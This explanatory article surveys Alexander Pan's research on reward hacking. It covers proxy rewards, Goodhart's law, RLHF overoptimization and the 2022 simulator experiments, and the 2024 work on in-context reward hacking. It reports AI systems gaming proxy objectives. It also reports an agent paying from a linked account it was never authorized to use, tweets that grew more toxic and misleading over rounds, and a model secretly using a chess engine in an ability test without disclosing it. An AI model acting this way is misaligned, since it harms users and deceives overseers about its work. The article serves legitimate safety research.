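# Alexander Pan on why reward hacking grows with model capability

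## Proxy rewards, Goodhart's law and the question Pan asked

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its score on a measurable objective by exploiting a flaw in that objective, at the expense of what its designers wanted. The computer scientist Alexander Pan has studied how this problem changes as systems become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying strength on deliberately flawed objectives. The stronger agents often scored higher on the objective but did worse at the intended task, and sometimes the change was abrupt. Since developers keep putting more resources into their systems, Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced "in the absence of countermeasures". This forecast assumes that objectives and safeguards stay as they are, so it would not be refuted if reward hacking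 declined because developers improved both fast enough.

Pan studied mathematics and computer science at Caltech, then did a PhD at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Berkeley's list of *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) includes Pan's thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, which covers 2024 work by Pan on language models that exploit an objective during use, without further training. On a homepage archived in March 2026, Pan described working on safety at xAI, the company that makes the Grok models.

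### Watch-time and satisfaction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, using only the reward numbers, regardless of what they represent.

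The engineers of a site that recommends videos might want viewers to be glad, afterwards, that they watched. A measure of that would be the true reward, but nobody can collect it after every video, so the engineers train on minutes watched, which the site's servers already log. Minutes watched is the proxy reward, and the gap between it and the true reward is reward misspecification. The proxy is sensible because people tend to switch off what they dislike. But cliffhangers and outrage also keep people watching, and the proxy counts those minutes in full. Pan and colleagues use the same example, citing earlier research in which YouTube's emphasis on watch-time harmed user satisfaction.

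### Why a good correlation can fail

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. For example, students who understand a subject usually do better on exams, but if enough depends on the score, some will cheat and raise their scores without understanding the subject any better.

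A very simple model in El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, helps explain why the trouble might not start until optimization gets strong. In the model, the measure equals the goal plus an error. On the video site, the minutes a viewer spends on a clip equal its real worth to the viewer plus an error, which is large for clips that hold people for bad reasons. In a random sample of clips, the errors may be small compared with the differences in worth, so minutes are a good guide. But an optimizer picks the clips with the most minutes, and a clip can rank that high because of great worth or a large error. Which reason is more common depends on how common very large errors are.

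If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, and raising the measure further leads to worse results on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, as distinct from the weak form, in which extra optimization doesn't help with the goal but doesn't harm it.

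Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If its errors are thick-tailed, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, the limit for a correlation of 0.99 is around the best one in 50 billion, by their approximation. So a designer who has checked the correlation under ordinary conditions still doesn't know how hard it is safe to optimize, because that depends on the tails, where there is little data.

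The model describes picking from a list, but an agent in reinforcement learning does something more complicated. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in that setting in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They built small simulated worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states), drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, and increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They describe the pattern as common, "albeit not universal", which seems right, since a wrong proxy caused no such fall in about four out of five cases.

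Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable combinations form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function defines a direction in which reward increases. If two reward functions roughly agree, moving through the interior of the solid to increase one also increases the other. But once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along the surface, and the move that gains the most proxy reward may lose true reward.

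### The boat race and other anecdotes

Researchers had often seen this behaviour before Pan's paper. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an often-cited case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

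The boat race is an example of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is slightly wider than reward hacking because it also covers cases that involve no training, such as a student copying a classmate's homework. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from AI. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over.

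Krakovna and colleagues also made a claim close to Pan's thesis. They wrote that if a task is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. That is plausible, but a collection of anecdotes can't establish it, because people record the cases they notice and a typical entry describes one agent on one task. The lagoon story, for example, doesn't show whether a weaker agent would have finished the race or a stronger one would have found something worse.

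Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote that reward hacking had been "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". To study it systematically, they kept the task and the flawed reward fixed and varied the agent.

### Learned rewards

The boat race may only show that people are bad at writing reward functions by hand, a step that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each output a score. In the usual set-up, explained in Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one output to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Finally, they train the policy to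 produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

The reward model is still a proxy, estimated from a finite set of comparisons that are themselves imperfect evidence of what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, stress how much is lost when a single number represents many different values. They point out that features that often won approval in the training data, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can earn a high score by themselves.

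Human judges can also be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping it. Van Roy gives a subtler example from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People comparing short clips naturally favour progress towards the key. The reward model fitted to their choices rewarded reaching the top of the ladder in itself, and the agent stopped there. Van Roy concludes that learned rewards often work better than handwritten ones but remain prone to reward hacking.

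### Measuring the rise and fall

Later in 2022, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The true reward in RLHF is human judgment, which is expensive to collect, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. They could check the gold score at every stage.

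Their simpler method of optimization was best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization. To measure how much, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here between the answers before and after optimization. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

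R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy reward model. The first term is the early gain from optimizing and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

Take the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.1. At d = 2 the true reward is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. It peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. After that it falls, and by d = 10 it is back to 0, so all the optimization has bought nothing. Beyond that point the result is worse than the untouched model. The proxy score, meanwhile, has been going up almost throughout, so somebody watching only that score would see no reason to stop. (With real best-of-n sampling, d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or a d of about 3.2, to test a formula they had chosen from runs of up to 1,000.)

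The formula for reinforcement learning has a logarithm, R(d) = d(α − β log d), but R rises and falls in a similar way. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β. In the earlier made-up example, halving β to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles its height to 5. A better proxy is a countermeasure in Pan's sense, and its benefit here can be measured.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the model into conditions where the proxy's old correlation with the true objective no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) singles out this mechanism as hard to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up. Simple, well-behaved noise in the proxy would slow the gains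 without reversing them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the logarithmic formula also fit results from methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest empirical predecessor but notes that they yielded no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

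### More optimization or a more capable model

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the policy, the model being optimized, and their result is in some tension with Pan's. They compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize substantially faster, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

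They acknowledge that two model sizes are very few, and warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, so the trends could break down for stronger ones. Still, the result shows that the claim that "stronger optimizers" hack more can mean two things. It can mean that optimizing a given model further against a flawed proxy ends up hurting the true reward, which clearly happened in these experiments. It can also mean that a more capable model does more damage under the same amount of optimization, and they found no sign of that. In the 2024 work on direct methods, the smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, which points the other way.

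Part of the difficulty is that the two groups measure optimization differently. Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They count model size, training steps, and the detail of the agent's actions and observations as contributing to it, so a larger model has more optimization power by definition, other things being equal. Gao and colleagues measure distance from the starting point, so a large and a small model at the same distance have undergone the same amount of optimization. In their experiments, the larger model had moved less after the same number of training steps. A capable model could still do more harm by finding an exploit that a small one can't. Testing for this requires varying model size and training time separately, on tasks where such exploits exist.

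## The 2022 experiments: larger agents, higher proxy reward, lower true reward

Reward hacking is hard to study because designers usually can't measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by working in simulators, where they could compute any quantity they defined. They specified a true reward for each task, trained agents of different strengths on a proxy that differed from it in a known way, and recorded both rewards.

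### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they near the car in front. The COVID simulator models infections in a population like that of Austin, Texas. The agent sees test results and raises, lowers or maintains restrictions. In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin every five minutes to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river full of enemies.

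Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws in their proxies into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. In ontological misspecification, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time. In scope misspecification, it measures too small a region or period, as when a city monitors speeds on its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

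| Simulator | Kind | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in stronger agents | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
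| COVID | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, meaning the true reward dropped as agents got stronger. Four of those five showed a phase transition, a threshold at which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. Three of the four were in the traffic simulator.

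The design has three strengths. A city or hospital might well choose these proxies, the domains have little in common, and the table includes the four proxies that caused no problems.

### Four ways to make an agent stronger

Optimization power can't be measured directly, so Pan and colleagues varied it mainly through the size of the neural networks. They changed width and depth, which varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. In the five cases of misalignment, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

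A larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so Pan and his co-authors ran three further checks. In one, they varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, using a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but further training lowered the true reward. This smooth-movement proxy looks harmless in the table, which is based mainly on network size, so a proxy can seem safe when one measure of capability increases and still cause harm when another does.

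In the traffic simulator, they varied how finely the agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. In the COVID simulator, they improved the agent's observations by testing a larger share of the population. As the agent's control or information improved, the proxy reward stayed about level in both cases and the true reward fell, though only slightly in the COVID test.

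In these two experiments, the agents moved to policies that scored about the same on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Someone watching only the proxy would have seen almost no change. Because the agents gained so little proxy reward, these experiments are also the weakest support for the idea that stronger agents exploit a proxy more successfully.

### What the larger agents did

The clearest example is the on-ramp. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars into the highway traffic, slowing the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered them, never had to slow down to let them in.

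As an illustration, suppose ten cars are driving at 20 m/s, so each takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. The agent then holds one car at 0 m/s, which lets the other nine drive at 25 m/s and finish in 40 seconds. If the held car's trip takes 300 seconds, the mean speed rises from 20 to 22.5 m/s, but the mean trip time also rises, from 50 to 66 seconds. Holding the car back increases the mean trip time whenever that car takes longer than 140 seconds. If it never gets onto the highway, the true reward keeps getting worse for as long as the simulation runs, while the mean speed stays high.

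In the COVID case, the proxy counted health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write that optimizing this proxy produces a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

The glucose case is more debatable. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who has trouble paying for treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so ten extra units a day would have to prevent a visit roughly every 14 months to pay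 for themselves.

Many people would prefer the safer treatment. Whether choosing it counts as misalignment depends on whose interests define the true reward, and later researchers using the same simulator reversed the rewards, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. The case shows that a stronger agent will sacrifice whatever its reward leaves out, but it is a poor example of an agent doing something nobody would want.

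In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. A flawed proxy need not be dangerous if the skills it requires also serve the real goal.

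However, the harmless results may not hold for stronger optimizers. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports using a language model to optimize policies in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, with reward functions from the 2022 work. In traffic and glucose, the language model's policies scored substantially higher than the best policy that reinforcement learning found with the same amount of simulated experience. Ordinary training evidently misses some high-scoring policies in these simulators, and some of those might exploit a proxy that looked safe in 2022.

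### Hacking with a well-correlated proxy

To test whether the proxies were simply bad ones, Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once when less than 1% of its training was complete and once at its highest proxy score. Training lowered the correlation, but it generally stayed high. It was negative only in the merging case, where the proxy used speed in place of commute time.

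A designer would naturally test a proxy this way, but several proxies passed the test and still led to worse outcomes. The blocked on-ramp doesn't illustrate this problem, because the designer would have seen a warning in the correlation.

### Whether the sudden drops are real

If the true reward declined gradually with size, a developer could measure it in a few small models, extend the trend and stop in time. With a phase transition, small models give no such warning. In the traffic simulator, the small networks had their cars merge, and a developer could not have predicted from any amount of data on those merges that a larger network would have its cars stop on the ramp.

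The toy example suggests why such a jump can happen. Merging earns 20 on the proxy and blocking earns 22.5, so an agent that can find both strategies will block. If blocking earned 19.9, the same agent would merge. A small change in which strategies the agent can find, or in what a strategy earns, can therefore switch it from merging to blocking. The mean trip then jumps from 50 to 66 seconds, because nothing in the training constrains trip time.

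But four transitions is a small sample, and three of them come from one simulator with the same model of human drivers, so they are closer to two independent observations than four. They show that phase transitions can occur under ordinary training, but they are weak evidence of how often to expect them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) raised a more general doubt in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in language models above a certain size because of the choice of metric. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its score on whole sums rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under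 two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Testing too few large models can also make a smooth curve look like a step.

The objection partly applies to the traffic results, even though average commute time isn't an all-or-nothing score. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so over a kilometre, slowing from 20 to 10 m/s adds 50 seconds, while slowing from 2 to 1 m/s adds 500. If larger networks had driven the ramp cars more and more slowly, a steady change in behaviour would have shown up as a sudden drop in the true reward.

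Cars controlled by small networks merged, while those controlled by large networks stopped. This is a change in the behaviour itself, so using a different metric wouldn't remove it. There might still be intermediate strategies at network sizes that Pan and colleagues didn't train.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that real jumps never happen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous metrics and still found a tipping point, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. Neither paper is about reward hacking, but both are evidence against the idea that sharp changes in neural networks are always artefacts of scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence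 as stronger if it survives a change of metric and comes with a mechanism. The on-ramp case has a clear mechanism, which most claimed jumps lack.

### Polynomaly: looking for policies that have gone wrong

A developer who can't predict reward hacking from trends might try to catch a bad policy before deploying it. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, called Polynomaly. A detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted one, which people have verified as acceptable though not the best possible. Without access to the true reward, it must classify the unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. The policies came from the traffic and COVID simulators, and one of the researchers labelled them by their true reward, leaving out the ambiguous ones. The trusted policies were small or medium networks.

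The baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies act. At each step of a run, they compare the probabilities that the policies give to the possible actions, then take the mean or the range of these distances over the run. One of the distances is the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1 and the unknown one with probability 0.9, and the only alternative is not to brake, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is about 0.63.

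Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so none was dependable. Distance from the trusted policy also can't show whether a new policy is worse or better, and developers train new policies hoping to improve on the trusted one. Adding a detector to the training objective would create another problem, because the agent would then optimize against the detector too.

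### Correlated proxies

Pan and colleagues called an agent misaligned if it did worse than weaker agents. This definition doesn't specify how good a proxy has to be before its failure counts as hacking, or how bad the outcome has to be. Laidlaw (2025) said in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that the lack of a formal definition had held back better methods of prevention.

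In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) answer both questions using a base policy, which is a pattern of ordinary behaviour such as typical human driving. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

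Speed is a reasonable proxy by this definition in the on-ramp case, because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in typical human driving. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in the behaviour of their own agents. The correlation depends on the behaviour being measured, so a designer who checks it on human drivers learns nothing about cars that stop on the ramp for good.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

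T ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure, the frequency with which it visits each situation and takes each action there, has moved from the base policy's. Take r = 0.8. If G = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the agent pushes on to G = 1.1 but χ² reaches 4, the bound is −0.125 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The bound applies only if the new policy stays within situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces.

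Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward during training. The usual penalty in RLHF compares only the actions that the trained policy and the base policy would take in the same situation. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the base policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The Polynomaly detectors also compare actions, so they could miss the same kind of drift.

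They tested this on Pan's traffic, COVID and glucose simulators but not Riverraid, and added a small grid world and an RLHF task. In their glucose task, cost is the proxy and the patient's health is the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the three reused simulators, with each penalty at its best setting. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
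|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, all three proxies led to results far worse than the base policy's. The occupancy penalty prevented this and recovered about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about a fifth in the COVID task. The penalty keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour, which is safe but also rules out good policies that look unusual.

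The detailed traffic results also support the view that phase transitions are changes in kind. With the χ² penalty on situations and actions at a strength of 0.00004, the median true reward was −1.15 thousand. It was −1.35 thousand at 0.00002 and −54.35 thousand at 0.00001. At 0.00002, the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30 thousand, so some runs must have failed badly even though most did not. We would expect this split if an agent either finds the exploit or doesn't.

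The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer can't do when the true reward is unknown. They also found that the trained policies still visited situations the base policy never reaches, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Their alternative trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation between proxy and true reward. It did better in the worst case, but the designer still has to choose what correlation to assume.

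Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the proxy instead. They collect preferences between runs of the optimized agent and runs of a reference policy, then use them to learn a correction to the proxy. In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so they matched the designer's goal more consistently than human preferences would. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including penalties of Laidlaw's type. When they optimized the repaired rewards for longer, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and COVID simulators but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator.

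## The 2024 experiments: language models that exploit objectives while in use

The agents in the 2022 experiments learned their exploits during training. In *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can also exploit objectives after training, when their weights no longer change. A deployed model posts text, calls software tools and moves money, and the results return as part of its next prompt. Each pass through this loop gives the model another chance to improve its score on the user's objective.

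Their real-life example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A user extracted Sydney's hidden instructions and tweeted them. In a later conversation with the same user, Sydney retrieved the tweet and became hostile.

### Two ways to optimize without training

Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt call the effect in-context reward hacking (ICRH). Let w₀, w₁, …, wₙ be the successive states of the world given to the model. R measures the objective in the model's instructions, and S measures a harmful side effect that the user would want to avoid but may not have mentioned. The loop produces optimization if R(w₀) < R(wₙ), and ICRH if S(w₀) < S(wₙ) as well.

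This definition is easy to check but loose. It compares only the first and last states, and it doesn't require the harm to outweigh the gain or contribute to it. A bot whose tweets became far more engaging and very slightly ruder would qualify. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires the true reward to fall below that of ordinary behaviour.

The loop can work in two ways. In output-refinement, the model improves on an earlier attempt at a piece of work. If a company wants engagement on Twitter, for example, the model posts a tweet, sees how much engagement it gets, and writes another with the first one in its prompt. The more engaging tweet becomes the starting point for the next. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that each candidate builds on the previous winner. Pan's dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, reproduces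 a run in which GPT-3.5 first announced the resignation of the British prime minister Liz Truss in the style of a news bulletin. A later version, which began "From Leading Lady to Lamented Loser!", was more engaging.

In policy-refinement, the model changes its approach when something blocks it. Another run in the dissertation has GPT-3.5 paying $332 to someone called John:

1. The agent tries to send the money from the user's savings account and gets an error, because the balance is too low.
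2. It tries to add $1,000 to that account and gets a second error, because the bank details are invalid.
3. It lists the user's linked accounts and finds a checking account.
4. It sends the $332 from the checking account, and the payment goes through.

Each step is a reasonable response to the previous error, and the last one completes the task. But the user never said the agent could draw on the other account.

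The agents of 2022 couldn't have improvised like this. Reinforcement learning usually needs hand-designed rewards when feedback is sparse, and an error message is very sparse feedback because it shows that something failed but not what to do instead. A language model can find a workaround after one such message because it was trained on so many kinds of task. Pan and colleagues therefore expected ICRH to appear in more settings as models gain skills. They also expected it to be less predictable than ordinary reward hacking, because every new tool gives the model something else it can change.

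### The tweet experiments

The first of six experiments tested whether feedback alone produces optimization. GPT-4 wrote items to suit an objective, such as an engaging tweet, a memorable tagline or a sincere apology. The 80 test cases covered 20 pairs of item and objective, with four topics each. Over 11 turns, GPT-4 had to meet the objective better than in its previous attempt. Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then compared the results in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into scores using the same kind of preference model as in RLHF. All three judges preferred the versions written after one round of feedback to the originals, and the scores tended to keep rising.

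The second experiment also measured a side effect, toxicity. GPT-4 wrote tweets on 100 news topics in the style of Fox News, MSNBC, Breitbart or Occupy Democrats. After each round, GPT-3.5 picked the more engaging tweet, new or old, and GPT-4 built on the winner. Perspective API, a widely used classifier, scored the tweets for toxicity. Engagement and toxicity both rose over the rounds for all four outlets, and a second toxicity classifier gave similar results.

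The rise in toxicity was consistent but small. The plotted averages run from roughly 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so the typical final tweet was shrill rather than abusive. One series about the crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district started with the death toll and a call for prayer. By the eleventh round, it included blame for "FAULTY leadership" and a warning that readers' city could be next.

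"Engagement" here is GPT-3.5's estimate of how engaging people would find the tweets, which no real person read. The experiment therefore shows that a model can optimize against a simulated audience and produce nastier tweets in the process. Real users might reward something else, or punish the nastiness.

### The tool-use experiments

To study policy-refinement, the researchers used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the software tools. They altered the simulator so that each task included zero to three errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each attempted the tasks under two prompts, one plain and one that asked for helpful and safe behaviour.

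In the third experiment, GPT-4 graded how helpful the agents were, and *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* reports that helpfulness increased with more rounds of errors. But this measure is a running total, so the value for two errors includes the helpfulness scores for all tasks with two errors or fewer. If there were ten tasks at each level, and the average score fell from 3 with no errors to 2, 1 and 1 with one, two and three errors, the total would still rise from 30 to 50, 60 and 70. The result shows that agents could recover from errors and finish some of the tasks, but not that errors made them better at the objective.

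The fourth experiment is more informative. The researchers split each run with three errors into four segments at the errors, and had GPT-4 grade the worst violation of the user's constraints in each segment from 0 to 3. Violations tended to become more severe after each error, for both models and both prompts. However, agents may be doing riskier things later in the task regardless of the errors. A further test partly addresses this problem. When the researchers raised the probability that any tool call would fail, GPT-3.5 committed more violations on the same 144 tasks.

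### Do larger models do it more?

The fifth experiment bears most directly on Pan's argument that reward hacking grows with model capability. It repeated the tweet experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's small, medium and large models of early 2024. All three wrote in the style of NPR, a relatively neutral broadcaster. The larger models' tweets were both more engaging and more toxic.

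Given a headline about a defamation case against Fox News, Haiku still sounded much like a news report after ten rounds. Opus began with a sober account of the judge's ruling and finished with "BOMBSHELL: Fox News CAUGHT red-handed pushing election LIES!", even though the trial hadn't started. A toxicity score doesn't capture that Opus treated the allegation as proven, so the measured side effect may understate the harm.

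Pan argues that larger models are more likely to exploit incomplete instructions because they are better at following instructions. Opus became more engaging each time, as the prompt asked, while Haiku mostly failed to. By this explanation, the problem comes from competence, as it did with the large traffic networks that learned to block the on-ramp.

Unlike the 2022 experiments, this design separates the effect of the model from the effect of extra optimization. All three Claude models went through the same number of rounds, so the difference between them comes from the model. Gao and colleagues had looked for such a difference between two policy sizes and found almost none. But Pan tested only one task and three models from one family, and the models may differ in their safety training as well as their size. This evidence can support the dissertation's statement, in the text introducing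 the experiment, that scaling "sometimes" makes ICRH worse, but not the broader claim in a heading that ICRH "worsens with scale".

### Can a better prompt prevent it?

The sixth experiment tested whether adding a missing requirement to the prompt would solve the problem. The prompt told GPT-4 to write a more engaging tweet "that is not toxic". Toxicity still rose over the rounds, but by less. In slides presented at the ICML conference in 2024, Pan and colleagues wrote that "ICRH is not mitigated by prompting or scale". For prompting, that overstates the result, since a smaller rise is a form of mitigation. The dissertation's claim that better prompts are "insufficient to eliminate" the effect is more accurate.

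The slides give two general reasons for not relying on prompts. People forget to include safety constraints, and models don't always obey the ones that are included. The dissertation adds that some constraints are hard to put into words. For instance, a rule that a chatbot mustn't manipulate people would have to define what counts as changing someone's beliefs.

If larger models exploit vague instructions because they follow instructions well, they should also respect an explicit constraint better than small models do. The fifth and sixth experiments don't show whether this is true, because the researchers tried the non-toxic prompt only on GPT-4.

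A much newer model did respond strongly to a change of wording. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", but Astra had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in 20 of 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the judgments to come from the model's own thinking. With this definition, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 games and lost them all.

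Five games is a small sample, because a model that cheated 45% of the time would still produce five clean games about once in 20 attempts. But Hoang then tested 41 shorter wordings and ran ten new games with each of the five most promising. Simply replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 game in 10, and three of the other wordings reduced it to 0 in 10. With the fifth, which included "your own knowledge", the model used the engine in 3 games out of 10.

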